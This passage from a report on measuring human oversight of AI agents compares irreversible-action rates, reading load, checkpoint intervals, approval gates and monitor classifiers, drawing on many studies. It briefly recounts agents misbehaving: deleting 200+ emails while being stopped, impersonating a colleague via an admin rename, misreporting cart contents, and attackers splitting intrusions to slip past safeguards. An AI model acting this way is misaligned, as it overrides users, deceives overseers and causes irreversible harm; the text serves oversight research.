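| State-changing steps, if one in six | 4 | 20 |
| Irreversible actions, if 0.8% | 0.2 | 1 |

An overseer who tried to follow every action would face a permanent alarm flood at either rate. Following only irreversible actions would be about as demanding as working in a well-run control room, even at the faster rate. At 2.5 calls a minute, one person could oversee five agents before reaching one irreversible action per ten minutes. The middle row is more worrying, because four actions per ten minutes is twice the sub-optimal level and 20 is a flood.

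Checking an agent's actions is easier than responding to alarms in some ways and harder in others. An alarm means something is going wrong, whereas most emails an agent sends to customers are probably fine and take less than ten minutes to check. But a control-room operator is paid to watch the plant, while a developer is often doing something else. Engineers also set alarms to go off while a measurement is still approaching a dangerous value, but an agent about to send an email gives no warning unless someone has built a pause into the system.

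### When rare actions come together

Control rooms also show why a good average can mislead. Reising and Montgomery collected alarm data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American plants. About a third met the target of averaging less than one alarm per ten minutes. None stayed within the limit of ten alarms in every ten-minute period, and only two came close. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms.

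HPOG, a human-factors group for the oil and gas industry, gives a more extreme example in its briefing on alarm handling. Operators at the Longford plant in Australia received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or about 2.4 every ten minutes. During one incident they received 8,500 at 12 a minute, roughly 50 times the average rate. According to HPOG, operators facing even 10 alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list.

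An agent's irreversible actions probably cluster too, because an agent asked to clear out an inbox or notify a list of customers will take many of them in a row. If they occurred independently, at an average of one every ten minutes, two would fall in the same minute only about once in four hours. Summer Yue's agent permanently deleted more than 200 emails while she was trying to stop it, and an average over her whole week would have hidden that.

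Staging reduces this problem. The agent prepares its changes somewhere harmless, such as a drafts folder, a test copy of the database or a separate branch of the code, and a person releases them together, so 200 deletions need only one decision. The software has to enforce the pause, because an agent can lose an instruction to wait, as Yue's agent did. Staging also doesn't reduce the amount of checking, because the person still has to look through the list of 200 emails before approving it.

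### Labelling an action before it runs

A researcher can read a log the next day and work out which actions did damage. Live intervention requires a person or a program to judge whether an action will do damage before it runs, and that judgement is often uncertain.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action can reach an acceptable result at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. They classed 62% of the tools as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. Many tools come with hints from their makers, such as whether the tool only reads data. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the class implied by these hints differed from Waghmare and Sufi's. In 61 cases, the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask for approval.

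Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools with the help of an AI model. Of the 148 ratings he settled on, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more severe and 6 were less severe. He rated 65 of the sampled tools as irreversible, compared with 34 in the original labels. The sample deliberately included many borderline tools, so agreement would probably be higher for a typical set. One co-author working from AI suggestions also isn't an independent check. But the review nearly doubled the number of tools rated irreversible, so the 0.8% could also change a good deal under a different definition.

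Part of the difficulty is that the effect of a particular call is hard to predict from the tool's name. A terminal can list files or erase a disk. Stein notes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has obvious risks, but a general-purpose tool such as a browser can download a needed file or malware. The effect also depends on the surrounding data. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 tasks in which a routine change becomes harmful because of what it touches, such as a mailing list that includes people outside the company.

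The usual reply is to gate known classes of action by default and to treat anything unknown as dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi's system labels any unrecognised call irreversible. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, does the same for unregistered effects and works out each tool's class from the effects the tool can have. A tool's maker can declare it less reversible than its effects imply, but the system will not start if the maker declares it more reversible.

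Cautious defaults produce many approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's old approval default led people to stop paying close attention to what they approved.

Waghmare and Sufi measured the trade-off by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs, mostly customer service and office tasks, and counting where each type of gate would have required approval. In harmless runs, a gate on every call that writes something would have required approval for 1,895 of the 8,761 calls, or 22%. A gate on high-severity calls alone would have required it for 1,087, or 43% fewer. Some runs contained a successful attack, and in 29 of these the analysts could identify the action responsible. The gate on all writes would have paused 18 of these 29 attacks, and the narrower gate only 9.

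A classifier can replace the fixed rules, as in Claude Code's auto mode. According to the blog gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's own tests, a quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and a second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the full system missed 17% (about nine), compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

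Because dangerous actions are so rare, small error rates matter a lot. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a labeller that wrongly flags 8.5% of the others raises about ten false alarms for each irreversible call. If it wrongly flags only 0.4% of the others, correct flags outnumber false alarms by two to one, provided it catches nearly all the irreversible calls.

### What an undo can restore

Whether an action is irreversible also depends on circumstances that can change after someone labels it. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for a full restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state completely, whoever is responsible for the undo must have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Grigorev's recovery ran into trouble on the first condition. He could have recovered much sooner with a copy stored elsewhere.

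Their experiments show that an undo can easily fail. After an agent edited a file and another writer changed a different paragraph, they restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, which removed both changes. Merging the versions undid the agent's edit and kept the later work, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another test, they closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box. Reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would be wrong for some users.

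Developers can make more actions reversible by saving the old state automatically. *L3M* saves a copy of a file before an agent's file tool writes to it. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, takes a snapshot before file deletions, configuration changes and database writes. Neither can take back an email that someone has read, and *Parallax* requires human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

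This is a strong reply for work inside a company's own files and databases, but it made little difference in Waghmare and Sufi's replay. Saving private files before the agent added to them would have removed one of the 1,904 approval prompts that their most complete gate raised in the harmless runs. Most of the prompts came from other kinds of action.

Recovery can also require judgement. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between plans for repairing damage an agent had done. Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. People who disagree about what a good recovery looks like will sometimes disagree about whether an action counts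 as reversible.

### Harm from harmless steps

The metric also assumes that damage comes from individual actions that someone could recognise as dangerous. Li and colleagues describe an agent that installs what appears to be a routine software update from the vendor's official server. Attackers have taken over the server and signed a malicious update with a stolen certificate. Every step looks safe to the agent, but the computer then joins an attack on other machines. The hackers who used Claude Code for espionage deliberately split their intrusions into innocent-looking tasks.

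Some researchers therefore judge the whole sequence. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the safeguard of the same name, grades coding agents on their actions and on the project's final state. Before an agent makes a planned series of calls, *POLAR* (2026) searches for a way to reverse them. It scores a call slightly lower than a fully reversible one if someone can compensate for it at a small loss, and gives zero to a call with an external side effect. The losses add up over the series.

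A simpler approach is to let earlier reads change the label of a later action. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, once an agent has read some data, any call that could send information out counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes visiting a web page, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the address. In the replay, this rule would have paused all 29 identified attack actions, compared with 18 for the gate on writes, and it added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web visits as possible leaks, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

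The rule works only if software tracks every read. Even when a person ignores the thirty files an agent opens, the system that decides when to alert that person has to take them into account.

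## The case for measuring what a reviewer must read

An overseer who sees only an agent's irreversible actions still has to read enough to judge each one. If one such action comes up every ten minutes, the overseer has at most ten minutes to read about it. Ten minutes is plenty for a short email but not for a 2,000-line code change, and an agent can send the email or merge the change with a single tool call.

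Reading load captures this difference. Suppose an agent runs a hundred commands of ten words each, and a person takes two seconds to decide on each one after reading it. Reading and judging all hundred takes about seven and a half minutes. Reading the 2,000-line change at 40 lines a minute takes 50 minutes. The commands are therefore about a seventh as much work as the change, although counting actions would make them seem a hundred times as much.

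Developers' complaints support this argument. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. It found that 55% had trouble reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Of ten supervision tasks, developers most often rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding (59%). The respondents were volunteers from social media and a paid panel, and they described their impressions instead of timing themselves.

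### From words to minutes

The time a person needs for an action is roughly:

*time to judge* = *words to read* ÷ *reading speed* + *time to decide*

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 5.3 tokens a second.

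At 2.5 calls a minute, the overseer has 24 seconds for each call. If deciding takes five of those seconds, the overseer can read about 75 words. At 12 steps a minute, reading 20 words per step leaves the overseer no time to decide.

In the *TraceLab* logs, Zhu and colleagues found that the median Claude Code step produced 252 tokens, which take a person 48 seconds to read. The longest 1% of steps each produced at least 6,571 tokens, which take more than 20 minutes.

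The figure of 238 words a minute is for ordinary prose, but agents also write code, file paths and error messages, which most people probably read more slowly. A reviewer can go faster by skimming, but Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have several "gears" other than reading and scanning. Someone who reviews a log at three times the normal speed is therefore probably scanning it. Scanning can find a word like "delete" if the reviewer knows to look for it, but it's a poor way to tell whether a deletion is a mistake.

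### Writing speed and average output

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares this reading speed with the writing speeds in the *TraceLab* logs. Codex wrote a median of 33.9 tokens a second and Claude Code 46.8, about six to nine times the reading speed.

These speeds apply only while the model is generating. A reader can catch up while the agent waits for its tools. The logs contain 186.9 million output tokens over 2,783 hours of work on users' requests. That averages about 19 tokens a second, or three to four times reading speed.

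Some of this output is encrypted reasoning, which a reviewer can't see. For Codex, reasoning made up 36.8 million of 90.1 million output tokens, or 41%. Claude Code's logs don't list reasoning tokens separately. If Claude's share was similar, the readable output averaged about 11 tokens a second, only twice reading speed.

Output tokens leave out the results that tools return, such as the contents of a file or the errors from a test. Counting both the agent's output and these results, the conversation grew by an average of about 1,750 tokens with each round of tool calls, or 55 tokens per second of work, over roughly 314,000 rounds.

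| What the reviewer tries to read | Tokens a second | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Output while the model is writing | 34 to 47 | 6 to 9 |
| All output, averaged over working time | 19 | 3.5 |
| The same without hidden reasoning (estimate) | 11 | 2 |
| Everything added to the conversation, including tool results | 55 | 10 |

Reading load thus has the same weakness as the other counts, because the result depends on what one includes. The lowest figure is probably fairest for a developer who reads the agent's messages and edits but trusts the tool results. A security reviewer looking for malicious instructions hidden in a web page would need to read the tool results too, and would fall behind much faster.

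Even twice reading speed is too fast for someone who wants to read everything as it appears. Many developers also run several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who had done this and found that three sessions at a time was the most common setup. Three agents at the average rate would together produce readable text at about six times reading speed.

### How much text each request produces

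Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) directly counted the actions and words that followed each prompt in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude also rated how much each user appeared to know about the task. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the counts, at a reading speed of 238 words a minute.

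| Sessions | Actions per prompt | Words per prompt | Words per action | Reading time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical novice | 5 | 600 | 120 | 2.5 minutes |
| Average of all sessions | 10 | 2,400 | 240 | 10 minutes |
| Typical expert | 12 | 3,200 | 267 | 13 minutes |

The figures of 12 actions and 3,200 words describe experts, though Long and colleagues quote them as if they applied to any user. The average is still high. A session typically had about four prompts, so reading all of the agent's output would take around 40 minutes, or 10 minutes per prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the agent took an average of 4.3 minutes per request, with a similar number of tool calls. The two datasets cover different people, but together they suggest that reading the output takes more than twice as long as producing it, which is roughly consistent with the estimate of 11 tokens a second.

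The comparison between novices and experts is another reason to measure reading load rather than count actions. Experts' prompts led to 2.4 times as many actions as novices' prompts but more than five times as many words, because each action came with more text. Some of this difference reflects the kind of work experts do. After Anthropic controlled for the task's type and estimated value, the user's occupation and several other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% to actions and 13% to words. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more words.

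About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, which is far more than a reviewer could realistically read. If each action came with the average 240 words, reading the text produced after a single prompt would take at least 100 minutes.

### Reviewing code is slower than reading prose

Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140–200 meaningful lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20–40. An eye-tracking experiment offers a rough check on the human figure. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but some segments were labelled as AI-generated.

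Reviewers looked at a six-line segment with nested conditions for an average of 15 seconds without the label and about 20 seconds with it. On a 25-line segment, the label added 15 seconds, or 60%, which implies about 25 seconds without it. Without labels, reviewers got through 24 lines a minute on the shorter segment and 60 on the longer one. Khojah and colleagues think complexity matters more than length here, so a count of lines or words can miss much of the reviewer's work.

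At these speeds, a 2,000-line change would take 33 to 83 minutes, counting only the time the reviewer's eyes rest on the code. Writing comments and looking elsewhere in the file would add to that. A large change also has connections between distant parts, which the researchers deliberately kept out of their short files.

These times don't show how long it takes to understand the code. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found them. Many participants said they had checked the labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it for longer, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as before, so they were not examining the lines in finer detail.

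Word count doesn't show how long a reviewer needs to decide, which is a problem for any measure based on reading speed. *Time to decide* is meant to cover everything that happens after reading, including working out what the code does and imagining how it could fail. That may take two seconds for a routine command, but for a change to a payment system it could take longer than the reading.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested what people understood after building a small game with AI help. Agent users who accepted changes file by file understood the code better than those who accepted them automatically. This suggests that looking at each change helps, though people who review more carefully may have understood more to begin with. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot users' average. Users whose code had fewer lines and comments also tended to understand it better, so asking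 an agent for longer explanations may give reviewers more to read without helping them understand much more.

### Two experiments on trace displays

A display can change how much a person has to read about the same actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several displays on employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and leaves a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

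They began by watching 12 people run three tasks at once with the existing display. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had guessed the youth price when it couldn't find it. It did this in six attempts, and only three of those participants noticed.

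In another study, 12 people judged whether an agent's answers to finished tasks were correct, using three displays shorter than the full trace, which was always available. A flowchart showed the main steps, a "citation" display gave a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per task with the specification and about six and a half with the others. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

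The last study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each used both the original display and a new one, which linked a specification to highlighted evidence in the trace. Each person judged four answers per display, two of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
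|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting answers that were right. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but people who missed one were more confident in their mistake. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, the new display would count as a success under a metric based only on reading time.

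Yan and colleagues got a much better result with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failures in red. They took ten traces from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered five questions using VibeTrace and five using the ordinary terminal log. They got 95% right with VibeTrace, averaging 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with the log, averaging 99.7 seconds.

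The difference between the experiments probably has a lot to do with the questions. VibeTrace's users had to find something that was in the trace, and the question told them what to look for. Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether an answer about the outside world was right, and the fact that settled it could be on a page the agent had never opened. An overseer watching a live agent has to do some of both, usually without a question to direct the search.

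Both comparisons also used records of work the agent had already done. The people testing Magentic-UI took almost four minutes per answer, nearly as long as the average request in the *TraceLab* logs. An agent that didn't wait for its reviewer could have finished another request in that time.

Reading load depends on the display and on what the reviewer wants to know. VibeTrace's users needed less than half the time to answer questions about the same agent behaviour. Researchers with millions of logged sessions therefore cannot compute the load from the logs alone, but a company can reduce it without slowing the agent down.

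### What people leave unread

The most obvious objection is that nobody reads everything an agent writes, so the time needed to read it all is irrelevant. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that people don't read it all. The researchers watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers paid close attention during planning, and most read the plan carefully. When the agent started writing and running code, two looked away from the screen until it produced results or asked something. The paper's title comes from a third engineer's reaction to the output.

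Afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. The sample is tiny, and the study didn't measure how many words anyone read. Forgetting the number of functions also matters little when the Excel file looks right. But the engineers mostly judged the script by its output, and Catalan and colleagues point out that this could let malicious code or an unusual case go unnoticed.

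Developers who review code carefully are also selective about what they read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, about half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or using the internet, without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor sign that someone has also read the commands, which can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

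Selective reading can be sensible. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers and found that only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the versions that users saved. A developer who read every line as it appeared would spend a lot of time on code that nobody kept. However, the agent itself replaced only 8.1% of its code. People deleted most of the other discarded code, in many cases presumably after looking at it. Waiting until the agent finishes would therefore save much less reading than the 59.4% suggests, and it would be too late for live intervention.

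The full reading time is best used to set a limit on how much of the agent's text a person could have read. If the text takes ten minutes to read and the person has four, they must be skipping more than half of it. This makes the measure useful for checking a company's claim that its staff review everything. Whether the person could still stop a bad action depends on which part they skipped.

### Summaries and missing evidence

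The usual way to reduce how much a reviewer must read is to summarise. A hundred-word summary of a 2,400-word response cuts reading time from ten minutes to about 25 seconds. The saving is worthwhile only if the summary includes anything in the response that would change the reviewer's mind, and the summary's writer, usually a model, may not know what that is.

Summaries can mislead even a reviewer who reads them properly. In one of the Magentic-UI sessions, a participant asked for garlic puffs and fries along with a pizza. The participant read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the browser showed only two. A glance at the cart would have revealed the error, but reading more of the agent's text wouldn't have.

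A summary of the agent's method can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed the process most prominently, and people using it caught the fewest errors. The researchers prepared the improved display's checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display still showed a green tick.

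Developers seem aware of this risk. The regular users Yan and colleagues interviewed doubted agents' summaries because these often describe what the agent claims to have done without giving evidence. The users preferred a record of observable actions. VibeTrace builds its diagram from such records, which may be part of why it improved accuracy, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

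A good overview also doesn't necessarily make it easier to step in. Long and colleagues had 16 developers run several coding agents with and without a dashboard summarising each agent's progress. With the dashboard, the developers completed tasks 63% faster and supervised one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. Long and colleagues recommend giving people an easy way back from the overview to the underlying code and logs.

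Shortening the text can also make the metric misleading. If a company replaces a detailed log with the words "task complete", the displayed reading load falls almost to zero, and so does the reviewer's chance of finding a mistake. A single command can also leave out what the reviewer needs. Grigorev could read `terraform destroy` in under a second, but to judge it he had to know that the agent had replaced the current record of his servers with an old one, which the command didn't show.

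A fair measure would therefore count the evidence a person needs, whether or not it is on the screen. Researchers could estimate this by giving reviewers a mix of good and bad actions and recording how long they take to reach, say, 90% accuracy with a particular display. This takes far more work than counting tokens, and the result would apply only to similar reviewers and tasks. In the last Magentic-UI study, participants took almost four minutes per answer and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones, so their reading time was far below what a sound judgement would have required.

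Reading load also has to be compared with the time available. Thirteen minutes of reading is far too much if the agent keeps working, but may be merely annoying if the agent has to wait for the reader.

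## The case for measuring time between checkpoints

A long review is safe while the agent waits at a checkpoint. The danger comes between checkpoints, when the agent acts without a human decision, and the checkpoint interval directly measures how long that lasts.

Time between checkpoints is also the easiest of the four metrics to turn into a rule. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that the software around a model can impose approval checkpoints, which limit how much the agent does by itself. An employer could have that software halt every agent after ten minutes, and an auditor could later check the timestamps without reading the agent's commands. A limit on consequential actions is harder to enforce because someone first has to decide which actions are consequential.

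A fixed interval also limits how long a mistake can continue. If an agent stops every ten minutes and waits for a person, an error can run for at most ten minutes before a checkpoint, or five minutes on average if errors are equally likely to start at any moment. Halving the interval halves both numbers. The person still has to catch the error at the checkpoint. An action rate or a word count doesn't provide such a limit.

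### How long Claude Code runs

The best-known data come from Anthropic, which published turn lengths for Claude Code in February 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly.

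The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. It attributes the later dip partly to a doubling of the user base and partly to people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

Anthropic also found that supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something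 looks wrong. Experienced users may also have harder tasks, which need more correction.

These approval habits matter for the metric because an approval prompt doesn't end a turn in Anthropic's data, so a turn is not always one checkpoint interval. A five-minute turn might contain ten checkpoints for someone who approves every action, but it contains none for someone who has switched on auto-approval. Checkpoint intervals can therefore grow much longer while the median turn stays at 45 seconds.

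The median also doesn't show how much of the agent's running time falls in long turns. The median Copilot turn that Liu and colleagues recorded lasted 63 seconds, but the mean was 6.6 minutes, so the shorter half of the turns can account for at most 8% of the total running time. An error that starts at a random moment in that time will almost certainly start in one of the longer turns.

Suppose an agent has nine intervals of one minute between checkpoints and one of 41 minutes. The median interval is one minute and the mean is five, but the agent spends 82% of its time in the long interval. An error that starts at a random moment can run for an average of 17 minutes before the next checkpoint. The general formula for this average is the mean of the squared intervals divided by twice the mean interval. A company that wants to limit its exposure should report the longest intervals or set a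 maximum.

### Newer figures and other kinds of agent

Baumann and colleagues have more recent data on Claude Code, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions up to September 2026.

| | Anthropic (to February 2026) | Baumann and colleagues (to September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
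| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much code the agent writes |

The typical turn is less than half as long in the newer data, while the longest turns are somewhat longer. These differences may not be a trend, because developers who publish their sessions probably differ from Claude Code's other users. Nine in ten turns in the published sessions ended within a minute and a half.

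The two sources differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

Most corrections came after the agent had finished its turn, too late to count as live intervention. Users rejected the result, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, but interrupted only 4.5% of turns. Short turns make correcting afterward workable, since waiting 20 seconds for the agent to finish is often easier than interrupting it.

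Outside coding, developers often set tighter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran fewer than ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five. (The abstract gives the first limit as "at most 10".) The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' own networks, so today's figures could be quite different.

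Teams told Pan and colleagues in interviews that they deliberately limited their agents' steps because complex problems and unpredictable planning made long runs unreliable. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity, and identifies risks, in that order. It carries out each step on its own but can't change the sequence.

Ten steps can take a short time or a fairly long one. The *TraceLab* coding agents typically take about five seconds a step, or 50 seconds for ten steps. Their mean, which includes the slow builds and tests, is 28.3 seconds a step, or nearly five minutes for ten.

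### Why a five-hour time horizon is not a five-hour run

People often confuse running time with the "time horizon", a much better-known number that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes for each major model. Headlines about AI working alone for hours are usually based on this number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete successfully half the time.

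To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes a kind of average of their successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation doesn't use the agent's running time.

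Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a task that takes the person five hours would take the agent one hour.

The gap also appears in practice. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Anthropic contrasts this estimate with the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasts about 42 minutes. It warns against comparing the two figures directly because METR's tasks involve no human interaction, while real users interrupt Claude and Claude pauses for feedback.

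A METR note (2026) by one of the time-horizon work's main authors lists common misreadings of the metric, and the first is that a time horizon measures how long an AI can run independently. The note describes a time horizon as the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It also warns that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks.

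A time horizon gives a rough idea of how large a task someone might hand to an agent, but it doesn't determine how often the agent stops along the way. The same model can work on a five-hour task with an approval prompt every thirty seconds or with none.

### Faster agents and shorter turns

The metric's main weakness is that a faster agent does more between two checkpoints. When a model speeds up, its turns get shorter and the metric improves, even if a person has become less able to follow the work. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with turn length, noting that more capable models may finish the same work sooner and that subagents let more work happen at once.

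Anthropic has also released a fast mode for one model, Opus 4.6, that generates text 2.5 times as fast as usual. In the *TraceLab* sessions, the model accounted for about 40% of the agents' working time and the tools for the rest. If only the model became 2.5 times faster, the average request would take about 3.3 minutes instead of 4.3, but the agent would still make 10.8 tool calls and write just as much. The 25% shorter interval would count as an improvement, even though someone watching would have that much less time to read the same text.

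Clock time can also differ widely between agents that do similar work. *AgentTime* (2026) gave two coding agents the job of re-creating existing programs in a sandbox without internet access:

| Agent | Mean running time | Range | Mean share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 85 minutes | 10 to 177 minutes | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 17.5 minutes | 5 to 38 minutes | 60.5% |

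Claude ran almost five times as long as Codex and produced a slightly better program. If a rule paused every agent every 20 minutes, the average Claude run would have four checkpoints, while the average Codex run would finish before its first. Overseers would supervise Claude much more closely, even though the two agents produced programs of similar quality.

Parallel work adds to the problem. Claude Code used a subagent in 48% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that when Claude Code creates subagents, several run at the same time for more than half of the typical run. Three subagents working in parallel can do up to thirty minutes of work in ten minutes. Codex often creates subagents without running them simultaneously, so the same interval can cover different amounts of work in the two products.

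A short interval can also be too long if the damage comes early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 actions reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

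The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Both happened within the first 17 actions, or roughly the first four minutes if the agent worked at a steady pace. A checkpoint every five minutes would have come too late to prevent either, but it would still have saved a quarter of an hour of pointless waiting.

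Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in detail and found more encouraging evidence for regular checkpoints. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and its visible result typically appeared after another 67% of the run. A person checking halfway through would therefore often have looked after the error but before the failure. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, though the agents usually ignored it.

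This evidence calls for caution because a language model did the annotation and most of the runs were attempts to answer benchmark questions, where the main harm is a wrong answer at the end. An agent that can send messages or delete files may do damage well before it is halfway through a run.

### Counting what happens in each interval

Defenders of the checkpoint interval can answer the speed objection by also reporting how many actions the agent took in the interval, or how many of those actions had consequences. If a new model halves the interval but takes the same number of actions in it, the two numbers together show that the person is seeing the same amount of work in half the time.

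Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with a web agent on tasks such as finding a flight or a job advertisement. On the standard tasks, the agent averaged 7.1 steps in 93 seconds, and the person averaged 1.6 steps in 24 seconds.

| Agent | Running time | Actions | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent, mean standard task (Guo and colleagues) | 93 seconds | 7.1 | 13 |
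| Copilot, median turn (Liu and colleagues) | 63 seconds | 4 | 16 |
| Claude Code and Codex, mean request (Zhu and colleagues) | 4.3 minutes | 10.8 | 24 |
| Office-chat agent, single run (Wang, Wen and colleagues) | 22 minutes | 98 | 13 |

The web agent and the office-chat agent worked at the same pace, so an action rate would not distinguish them, even though one took 7 actions and the other took 98. Users in Guo and colleagues' study could also take over at any point, so the agent often ran for less than the full 93 seconds without human input.

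The pair is more informative when consequences are considered as well. At the earlier rough estimate of one irreversible action every fifty minutes, a 45-minute turn would contain about one. A reviewer might accept that for an agent editing test files, but not for one sending payments.

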